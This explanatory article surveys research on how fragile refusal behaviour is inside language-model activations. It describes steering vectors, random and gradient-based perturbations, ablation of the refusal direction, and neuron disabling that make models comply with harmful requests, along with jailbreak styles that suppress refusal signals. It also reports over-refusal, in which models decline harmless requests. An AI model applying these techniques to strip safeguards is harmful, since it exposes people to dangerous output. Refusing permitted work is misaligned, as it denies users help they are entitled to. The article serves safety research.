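# Local robustness of safety alignment in the activations of language models

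## What a refusal is and what activations are

Developers train most chat models to decline certain requests. A user who asks for bomb-making instructions, for example, usually gets a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help. Researchers call this reply a refusal, and they call the training that produces it safety alignment.

A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, and each layer works on the numbers that the previous layer produced. Adding a suitable vector to the activations at one hidden layer can make a model comply with a request it had refused, without any change to the prompt or to the model's weights (the parameters set during training and fixed afterwards). Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, produced this effect in Llama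 and Qwen models, even with random vectors. Both families are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and access the activations.

### From a prompt to a refusal

These models are transformers, stacks of similar layers that turn a text into a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. For example, the smallest model in Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers each and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

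Suppose a user types a harmful request of about 80 characters. The software wraps it in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the answer should begin. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on English text, so the request comes to about 20 tokens, plus a few for the template. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers.

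From there on each token has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. The attention part of the layer brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule, which in simplified notation is:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

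Here h(l) is the activation of one token after layer l, a(l) is the attention part's contribution and f(l) is the feed-forward part's. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel shared by all components, each of which takes the current vector as input and adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it. For a 20-token text, the example model's 32 layers produce 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers, and a researcher with access to the model can alter any of them.

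Attention at a given token can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model also predicts the next token from this position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls it the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input. The decision to refuse is presumably such a computation.

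After the final layer L, the model rescales the last token's vector (normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This step, the unembedding, gives 128,000 scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(next token) = softmax(W · norm(h(L)))

The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable one. When an aligned model receives a harmful request, that token tends to begin a stock phrase. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 91 greedy refusals of harmful prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 87 of them opened with "I'm sorry, but I". The openings are so regular that *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) scores a model's inclination to refuse from the first token alone.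 It takes the total probability P of tokens such as "I" and computes the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)).

Researchers can also use a tool called the logit lens to track how the apology forms inside the model. The lens applies the final normalization and unembedding to an activation from a middle layer, which, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) explains, estimates what the model would predict if it had to answer at that layer. Howard and colleagues used it on 17 refusals by the 28-layer Qwen model. At the position just before "sorry", that token did not rank first in any of the 17 cases at layer 18, but it ranked first in 14 at layer 22 and in all of them by layer 23. The word that expresses the refusal itself, such as "cannot", ranked first in 10 cases at layer 22 and in 15 at the final layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* found a similar pattern in a 28-layer model for a word that the prompt forbids,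 whose probability stayed near zero through layer 21 and changed sharply after that. These results do not locate the decision to refuse. Howard and colleagues point out that their readings show when particular words come to rank first, and that the cause may lie in earlier layers, in a form that the lens does not detect.

A refusal is a run of probable tokens, but they may not be overwhelmingly probable. Software often samples tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature flattens the distribution. Without altering the activations, Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new responses at a temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the responses were still coherent refusals. But when they drew ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at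 least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal.

### How training produces refusals

Pretraining produces a base model. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, and the resulting model continues whatever text it receives. An instruct model is the same network after further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, usually through supervised fine-tuning and then some form of preference optimization.

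In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies prompts together with the responses that the model ought to give. For a harmful prompt x the response y is a refusal. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

−Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. Put simply, each token of the refusal becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

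Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A common version is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each response, let r be its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The loss is −log σ(β[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The loss has no term for the activations, which change only as a result of the weight updates that produce this shift.

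Refusals make up a modest part of the training data. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, fine-tuned several open models on about 2.26 million examples, of which about 208,000 paired a harmful prompt with a refusal. Nearly three quarters of the training weight went to general instructions. For DPO, they sampled responses from the fine-tuned model itself. They preferred refusals to harmful answers on harmful prompts, and helpful answers to unnecessary refusals on harmless ones. Of the 58,272 pairs for the Swiss model Apertus, only 5,088 concerned harmful prompts, because the fine-tuned model never complied with most of them and so gave no bad answer to reject. The recipe for the open model Olmo 3, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces without its final reinforcement learning stage, has similar proportions, with 2.1 million examples for fine-tuning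 and then 150,000 preference pairs. One of its safety datasets, CoCoNot, contributes 10,957 examples and 2,203 pairs.

Post-training makes models refuse far more harmful requests. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The base model refused 21 of the harmful requests, a version from a different developer with only supervised fine-tuning refused 99, and Meta's own instruct model refused 98. None of the three refused more than one harmless request. Neuwinger and colleagues also conclude that models acquire most of their safety during instruction tuning, though figures for base models are rough. On several of their tests, fewer than half of the base Llama model's replies were clear enough to score.

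However, the word "instruct" in a model's name does not guarantee that the model will refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. Apertus has the opposite problem, over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues report that its 8-billion-parameter instruct model scored 82.6% on a test of over-refusal, while the base model scored 2.1%, though they judged about a fifth of the test's prompts to be harmful.

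Not every developer still trains models to choose between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from this approach with GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, a response to a safety-related prompt earned a reward equal to its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A model can therefore do well without refusing, by giving general information and leaving out the dangerous details. Gu and colleagues treat responses to harmful requests as effectively binary, either refusal or compliance, which suits models trained the older way better.

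### Disturbing an activation and scoring the answer

A perturbation is a vector δ added to an activation h, so that the model continues from h + δ instead of h. For example, δ could be 4,096 random numbers added at layer 15 to the activation of the last prompt token. The length of δ means little on its own, but dividing it by the length of h gives a relative size that can be compared between layers and models. If h has length 10 and δ has length 1, the relative size is 0.1. Since layers only add to the residual stream, δ stays in the running sum up to the final layer unless a later layer cancels it, and every later layer computes its contribution from the altered vector.

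A steering vector is a fixed perturbation chosen to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. Researchers usually compute one, as in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), by running the model on two contrasting sets of examples, averaging the activations of each set at some layer and subtracting one average from the other. If one set contains harmful requests and the other harmless ones, the result is the refusal direction. Du and colleagues added such a vector at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model went from refusing none of 100 harmless requests to refusing all of them. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), adding the vector makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes the model more likely to comply with harmful instructions that it otherwise always refused.

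Researchers measure how often a perturbation succeeds with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response. Neuwinger and colleagues measured a rate of 13.0% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without any perturbation, or 26 harmful responses to 200 requests in English. The rate under a perturbation therefore has to be compared with the model's unperturbed rate.

A simple way to decide which responses count as harmful is to search for stock refusal phrases and count every response without one as compliance. This method fairly often misclassifies responses. About a quarter of the refusals that Howard and colleagues sampled from the Qwen model at a temperature of 1.0 lacked a standard opening; one began "I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice." A badly scaled perturbation can also make a model produce gibberish, which the method would count as compliance even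 though it is harmless.

Most recent studies therefore use a judge model, a second language model that labels each response. Neuwinger and colleagues, for example, used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B and checked it against other judges. On 2,496 responses to harmful prompts, it agreed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct only 74% of the time. In almost all the disagreements, GPT-OSS-Safeguard labelled the response harmful and Llama did not, so their totals were 1,134 and 552 harmful responses. The two judges agreed in 95% of cases on whether a model had refused a harmless request. Most differences between models and training stages kept their direction whichever judge labelled the responses. An attack success rate is thus fairly unreliable taken alone, and rates from different studies may not be comparable, but a large change under one judge is better evidence.

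Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote of "insufficient local robustness in latent representations that persists even in well-aligned models". "Latent" here refers to the activations, the vectors inside the model, rather than its input or output text. A later version of the work, *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), omits the word "local" and states that "even well-aligned models lack robustness in the latent space". Under either wording, a model may refuse at the exact activation that a harmful prompt produces but comply at other activations close by, though neither sentence gives a distance.

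## What local robustness means for activations

The definition of local robustness comes from research on classifiers, such as networks that label images. *When to Trust AI* (2023) defines a network as locally robust at an input if it gives the correct label to every point within a distance ε of that input. "Local" refers to this neighbourhood around one input. A network can be accurate on a test set and still fail this condition at many of the inputs in it.

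For refusal, an activation takes the place of the image, and the model's behaviour takes the place of the label. Let h be the activation that a harmful prompt produces at a given layer and token. Let R(h) be 1 if the model refuses when it continues from h, and 0 if it doesn't. Refusal is locally robust at h with radius r if

R(h + δ) = 1 for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r,

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation δ. The robust radius ρ(h) is the distance from h to the nearest activation at which the model stops refusing. The same quantity appears in *When to Trust AI* as the maximal safe radius.

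A radius means little unless the researcher also specifies the layer, the tokens, the decoding method, the judge that decides what counts as a refusal, and the measure of length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the measure of length as part of the specification, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses the largest change in any single coordinate instead of Euclidean length. If each of 4,096 coordinates changes by 0.01, the largest change is 0.01 but the Euclidean length is 0.64. Lengths here are Euclidean.

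Local robustness is a worst-case property, so testing individual perturbations can disprove it but not prove it. For some networks, researchers can prove that no harmful perturbation exists within a given distance. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* examines verification methods that aim to do this. Experiments on large language models instead test particular perturbations. If a perturbation of length 3 ends the refusal, the robust radius is at most 3. If the model still refuses, the radius may still be much smaller than 3, because a perturbation in another direction might have worked.

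*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines an average-case version of robustness as the probability that a classifier keeps its label under random Gaussian noise. For refusal, this is the share of random perturbations of a given size under which the model still refuses. This share can be 99.9% even when the robust radius is tiny. The worst case is the relevant measure if somebody can choose the perturbation, but the average is more informative about accidental disturbances such as rounding errors.

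### A linear example

Suppose that a model refuses exactly when a refusal score, w·h + b, is positive. Here w is a fixed vector and b a fixed number. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, which can't be lower than −‖w‖‖δ‖ and reaches that value when δ points directly against w. The refusal therefore survives every perturbation shorter than

ρ(h) = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖.

This is the margin, the distance from h to the boundary where the score is zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the same result for any linear classifier with two classes. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) applies it to a detector that uses a language model's activations to find prompt injection (instructions hidden in the model's input). The detector raises an alarm when the activation's projection onto a unit vector reaches a threshold. The "latent robustness radius" of a harmless text is the threshold minus the projection.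 This radius concerns the detector's decision, not the model's own refusals, but the geometry is the same.

For example, suppose h has length 10, w has length 2 and the score is 1. The margin is then 0.5, or 5% of the activation's length, and the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is −0.25w.

A random perturbation usually moves the score much less than the worst perturbation of the same length, because its effect depends on the cosine of its angle to w. The squared cosines between a unit vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. A random perturbation must therefore be about √d times as long as the worst one to move the score as far. For d = 4,096 the factor is 64, so the example would need a perturbation of length 32, more than three times as long as the activation. Half of all random directions raise the score,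 so perturbations in those directions never end the refusal, however long they are.

The average-case figure follows from this. Gaussian noise with a typical length of r changes the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation ‖w‖r/√d. If m is the margin and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

P(refusal survives) ≈ Φ(m√d / r).

Noise of the same length as the activation (r = 10) would end the refusal about 0.07% of the time. Noise of length 32 would end it 16% of the time, and noise of any length would end it less than half the time.

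The formula can also be used to calculate the margin from a failure rate. If 5% of random perturbations of the same length as the activation ended a refusal, the margin would have to be about 2.6% of that length. In a linear model, even a low failure rate under long random noise therefore implies that a very short perturbation in the right direction would succeed. Real models are not linear, so this inference may not hold for them.

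### Plateaus in the residual stream

In a transformer, each attention or feed-forward part receives a normalized copy of the residual stream, so the direction of an activation matters more than its length. Many researchers therefore turn the activation instead of adding a vector to it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use the rule

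h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · u,

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to h and α is the angle of the turn. The length stays constant. Simply adding a perpendicular vector of relative size c turns the activation by arctan c, so the two kinds of experiment are easy to compare.

Real models often respond very little to a perturbation at first and then change abruptly as it grows, whereas the score in the linear example falls steadily. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in an *Interim research report*, ran 10-token passages through GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, and rotated the last token's activation at an early layer in random directions. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Researchers call this flat area an activation plateau. There was no plateau when the starting point was a random vector. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations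 composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) also reports that plateaus surround real activations but not random points.

Larger models have similar structure. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) changed the activation after the first layer step by step from one prompt's to another's, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For dissimilar prompts, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, while in untrained models the output changed almost linearly. The smallest Qwen2 model's output also changed almost linearly between two prompts that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", which Janiak and colleagues interpret as a sign that similar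 prompts share a stable region. They mention Gemma as an exception, though Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

The layers after the perturbation produce the plateau. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that in GPT-2 Large, plateaus become flatter and their edges sharper with more layers between the perturbation and the measurement. Holding the feed-forward outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. Many refusal experiments perturb a middle layer, which has fewer layers after it, so the plateau there is probably weaker than at layer 1 or 2.

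The cause of plateaus is unclear. One theory is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts interfere with each other and later layers must suppress the interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim find their results consistent with this but acknowledge that plateaus could reflect some other learned robustness.

Plateaus make a margin hard to estimate from the slope of the score at h. A linear estimate divides the score by the slope, which is close to zero on a plateau, so the estimate can be far larger than the true distance to the edge.

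The distance to the edge also depends on the direction. *Finding features in transformers* compares random directions with contrastive ones, computed like the steering vectors described earlier, in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The contrastive directions changed the later activations at much smaller angles than the random ones did. With the English-to-Mandarin direction in Qwen3-1.7B, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% for a turn of about 20°, or a relative size of 0.36. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier seen a similar difference in GPT-2, although Heimersheim later became less confident in that result.

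Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether 33 contrastive directions, including one for refusal, are special or merely sensitive. They turned activations towards each direction in a pair and towards mixtures of the two, then fitted an exponent p to the angles at which the plateau ended. Once the scale accounts for how sensitive each direction is, a mixture is as effective as either pure direction if p is 2, and needs a larger turn if p is greater than 2. The average p was 2.42 for contrastive directions and 2.03 for random ones. The difference is real but modest. For two equally sensitive directions and p = 2.4, the formula implies that an even mixture needs a turn whose sine is only about 6% larger than for either direction alone.

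The √d ratio doesn't always hold either. In a small artificial network with 8,192 input dimensions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that perturbations along known concept directions crossed the edge of the plateau at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3, and random ones at 5.93. The random ones had to be about 40% longer, while a ratio of √d would make them about 90 times longer. But the experiment counted any change in the output, and a random vector affects many concepts slightly, whereas the factor of √d applies to a behaviour that depends on a single direction. It is therefore a good guide to refusal only to the extent that refusal depends on a single direction.

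These plateau experiments mostly used ordinary text and early layers, and none measured whether a model still refused harmful requests. Still, they make the claim that refusal lacks local robustness more surprising, because a model whose output hardly changes must keep refusing. If short random perturbations at a middle layer do end refusals, either the plateau there is narrow or small changes build up as the model generates its answer.

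### What counts as small

Gu and colleagues describe their experiments as tests of "minor internal perturbations". They draw a vector δ of Gaussian noise and rescale it before adding it:

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's coordinates. After rescaling, δ′ has the same mean and standard deviation as h. The average squared coordinate of any vector is μ² + σ², so its length is √(d(μ² + σ²)). The two vectors therefore have exactly the same length. The relative size is 1 for every prompt, layer and model.

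If δ′ is perpendicular to h and has the same length, adding it turns the activation by 45° and makes it √2 times as long, because the sum of two vectors of equal length lies halfway between them in direction. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to h as long as the mean of the coordinates is small compared with their standard deviation. For example, if the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, the activation typically turns by 44.7°.

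Gu and colleagues also have a version that takes the sign of each coordinate of a gradient and rescales the resulting vector in the same way. In a linear model whose weights have a roughly Gaussian distribution, this vector moves the score about 80% as far as the best vector of the same length. It is therefore much closer to the worst case than random noise is, but in a nonlinear model a single such step may not find the shortest path to the boundary.

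Rescaling the noise keeps the output readable, but it doesn't make the perturbation small. Unscaled Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions has a length of about 64, however long the activation is. Without rescaling, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses (a measure of how improbable their tokens are, used here to detect gibberish) rose from about 890 to 620,000. With rescaling, it was about 700. Qwen models didn't need rescaling, perhaps because their activations are longer.

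Other studies use different scales. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a vector of length 1 by the average activation length at the layer and then by a coefficient between 0.25 and 2. The coefficient is the relative size for an activation of average length. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is a fraction of the activation's own standard deviation. This fraction ranges from 0.05 to 0.12 in the tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the activation's mean is small, the fraction is close to the relative size.

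| Study | Relative size | Turn, if perpendicular | Layers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 1 | 45° | One at a time | Last position, at each generation step |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 0.25 to 2 | 14° to 63° | One | All in the prompt and answer, except special tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | About 0.05 to 0.12 | 3° to 7° | Hidden states, not specified further | Not specified |

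The noise that Liu and colleagues use is the most plausibly local, at least for each addition, but the total may be larger. If they add independent noise of relative size 0.1 after each of 32 layers, and the layers neither remove it nor increase the norm of the residual stream, the total noise reaches a relative size of about √32 × 0.1, or 0.57. The model's perplexity on ordinary text nearly doubled at this noise level, from 8.3 to 15.9, which suggests that the total disturbance was not small.

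The lowest coefficient in Korznikov and colleagues, 0.25, is also fairly small. For their main comparison, they chose 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the model, because general abilities remained largely intact at those values. At 0.75, Llama-3.1-8B lost less than one percentage point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Preserving general abilities is a reasonable practical criterion, but it doesn't measure distance, and turns of 27° to 37° are not geometrically small. Coefficients of 1 and above are hard to call local.

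The perturbations of Gu and colleagues are not local in this sense either. A 45° rotation goes just past the 40° plateau in GPT-2 small, although that plateau was measured in a different model and at an early layer. An activation is also 45° from the midpoint between itself and a perpendicular activation of equal length. Two real activations usually point partly in the same direction, so the angle to their midpoint is likely to be smaller than 45°.

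Random noise of this length could still be considered minor because its length is spread across thousands of dimensions. Along any one direction fixed in advance, it typically moves the activation by only 1/64 of the noise's length, or 1.6%. If refusal depended on one direction, that would be a small change. The argument doesn't extend to the gradient version or to steering vectors, which concentrate their length on directions that matter. It also gives no reason to think that the rest of the noise is harmless.

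If a perturbation of relative size 1 breaks a refusal, the refusal's robust radius is at most the length of the activation, and could be far smaller. Testing perturbations of several lengths gives better evidence, because it shows how the failure rate changes as the perturbation shrinks.

The comparison also depends on how many tokens are disturbed. The definition above covers one activation, and it extends to several if the limit r applies to each. A new disturbance at every generated token is a harder test than one at the end of the prompt, because the altered early tokens become part of the text the model continues from, and later tokens can also draw on their altered activations through attention.

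### Inputs, activations and weights

Changing an activation is different from changing the prompt or the weights, although all three can end a refusal. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a user can replace, insert or delete a token but can't change one by 5%, and the ball of radius r in the definition has no direct equivalent for prompts. Editing the prompt changes activations at every layer, from the edited token onwards, but only to values that some prompt can produce, which may not include a given h + δ. On this view, adding a small vector to a token's embedding counts as an activation perturbation, because usually no text corresponds to the result.

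A change to the weights affects every prompt that the model processes afterwards. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and an error E creeps into the weights. The output becomes Wx + Ex. The error thus produces an activation perturbation, Ex, but one that depends on the input, and other layers with errors add their own. Liu and colleagues define robustness to such changes as an average:

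Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, f is the alignment loss, v is Gaussian noise and ρ sets its scale. A small value means that typical weight noise does little damage to the loss. It sets no limit on what the worst activation perturbation can do.

The categories partly overlap. Adding the same steering vector to one layer's output for every token is equivalent to adding a bias term, which a developer could build into the model permanently. Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation, can change both weights and activations. Liu and colleagues test one setting that rounds only the weights to 4 bits and another that also rounds the activations to 4 bits, so any loss of refusals in the second could come from either source.

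## How refusal is represented inside a model

Random noise usually has only a small component along any single direction in activation space, so its effect on refusal depends partly on how many directions control refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction is enough to control refusal. Later studies found several directions, separated the recognition of harm from the decision to refuse, and traced part of the behaviour to a few dozen neurons.

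### The refusal direction

Written as a formula, the refusal direction introduced earlier is

r = (1/n) Σ h(x) − (1/m) Σ h(y)

Here x runs over n harmful prompts, y runs over m harmless ones, and h is the activation at a chosen layer and token. The length of r is the distance between the average activation on harmful prompts and the average on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind and looked at the chat-template tokens that follow the user's instruction. Each pair of layer and token gives a different vector, so for each model they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while changing little else.

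The experiments covered 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. One experiment removed the direction r by setting each activation's component along r to zero at every layer and token. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but with r removed they mostly stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. The opposite experiment added r to the activations at one layer, which made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

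Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but "necessary" is too strong for Llama 2 at least, because something else in that model can also sustain a refusal. On a set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction from the 70-billion-parameter model gave an attack success rate of 62.9%, but only 4.4% when the model also received its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). For the 7-billion-parameter version, the rates were 79.9% and 22.6%. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen models, and further analysis suggested that its wording was not the only reason the two model families differed.

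### Several directions and cones

Averaging always gives one vector, so it can't show whether other directions also control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) instead used optimization to search for directions. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful prompts without changing its responses to harmless ones.

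They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given k perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_k, a cone is the set

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_k b_k, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero.

The non-negative combinations of two perpendicular vectors form a cone that fills a quarter of a plane, and those of three fill an eighth of ordinary space. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, researchers found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, the least effective ones were much weaker in cones with more dimensions, especially in small models. Larger models have longer activations (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one), which may leave room for more directions.

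Two perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore required that removing either direction leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting this condition, although each additional one had less effect on refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together ended more refusals than removing the difference-in-means direction. This is fairly good evidence that more than one mechanism is at work, but they acknowledge that they optimized all the directions on the same target responses and that other regions may exist. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) instead describes refusal as a region of closely related directions that need not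 be perpendicular.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as when a request lacks a needed detail or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53° to 66°. Yet adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

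The overlap between the directions makes their shared effect less surprising. When two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.5, each has a component of 0.5 along the other, so a large addition along one is also a substantial addition along the other. Removing a direction distinguishes the categories better. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in four categories unrelated to safety.

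### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

The formula for r contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones. Because the models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones, the resulting vector could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same formula to refused and answered prompts. This targets refusal more directly, but the two contrasts are nearly the same in a model that rarely answers harmful prompts or refuses harmless ones.

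In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template, they grouped by whether the model refused. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the earlier token gives a harmfulness direction.

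Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

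The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses a request. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence about the refusal direction because "No" is itself a word of refusal. The model may have assessed the request as harmless, or the added vector may just have made "No" more likely. A reader raised a similar point in the comments on the online summary of the work, and the reply conceded that the direction may simply elicit refusal tokens, which is a shallower effect than making the model decline to answer.

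The angle between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. They also examined successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal component and left the harm component intact, while prompts disguised as code lowered both. Reworded requests lowered the harm component but kept the refusal component high. The model still answered them, which is hard to explain if the refusal component alone decides the response. For the persona and reworded prompts, both components became strong again while the model wrote its harmful answer.

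Other evidence counts against a clean separation between harm and refusal. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured both components in standard deviations, calculated from 10,000 harmless prompts. Along the refusal direction, answered requests scored 2.5 to 3.1 and refused ones 6.3 to 8.3, and the harm scores followed the same pattern. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites findings on both sides. One group recovered a harm direction that remains after refusal is removed, while another found that effective jailbreaks suppress the representation of harm.

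The signals for refusal and harmfulness are probably distinct but correlated. If so, a perturbation can end a refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful, and refusal and recognition of harm may end at different perturbation distances.

### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

Many parts of the network contribute to a direction in the residual stream. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), a study from the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for the parts that produce refusals in Qwen3-4B, concentrating on feed-forward neurons. Each neuron computes a number a for each token and multiplies it by a fixed vector w. The feed-forward part of the layer adds the sum of these products to the residual stream. Qwen3-4B has 350,208 such neurons, 9,728 in each of its 36 layers.

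As a measure of refusal, they took the average score (before the softmax) of first tokens such as "Sorry" and subtracted the average score of tokens such as "Sure". A positive result predicts a refusal. To first approximation this measure is linear in the final activation, with some direction d, so a neuron contributes

(d · w) × Δa

to any change in it, where Δa is the change in the neuron's output. They compared harmful prompts with slightly altered versions and ranked the neurons by this product. The top 50, or 0.014% of the total, all lay in the last fifth of the network. Of these, 22 promoted refusal openings and 28 suppressed compliant ones.

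Disabling the 50 neurons cut the refusal measure by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Disabling 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. The model's responses are more informative about safety than this measure, and Liu, Li and Wu classified the responses to 520 harmful prompts.

About 80% of the responses changed format, but only three (0.6%) counted as harmful compliance, and all three still contained disclaimers. In 296 cases the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning, for instance that hacking is illegal and can have severe legal consequences. Another 96 responses became unclear, and some began as a story or an article before changing course. The unclear responses are more worrying, but the model still mostly withheld what the user had asked for.

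A smaller test in the same study is hard to reconcile with this. On the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, 12 of 14 refusals were counted as turning into compliance within 60 tokens. The test may have counted warnings without a refusal phrase as compliance. The average refusal measure was still positive at that point and became negative only in a test with 1,000 disabled neurons. However, the measure compares only two sets of opening words, and a warning can begin with neither.

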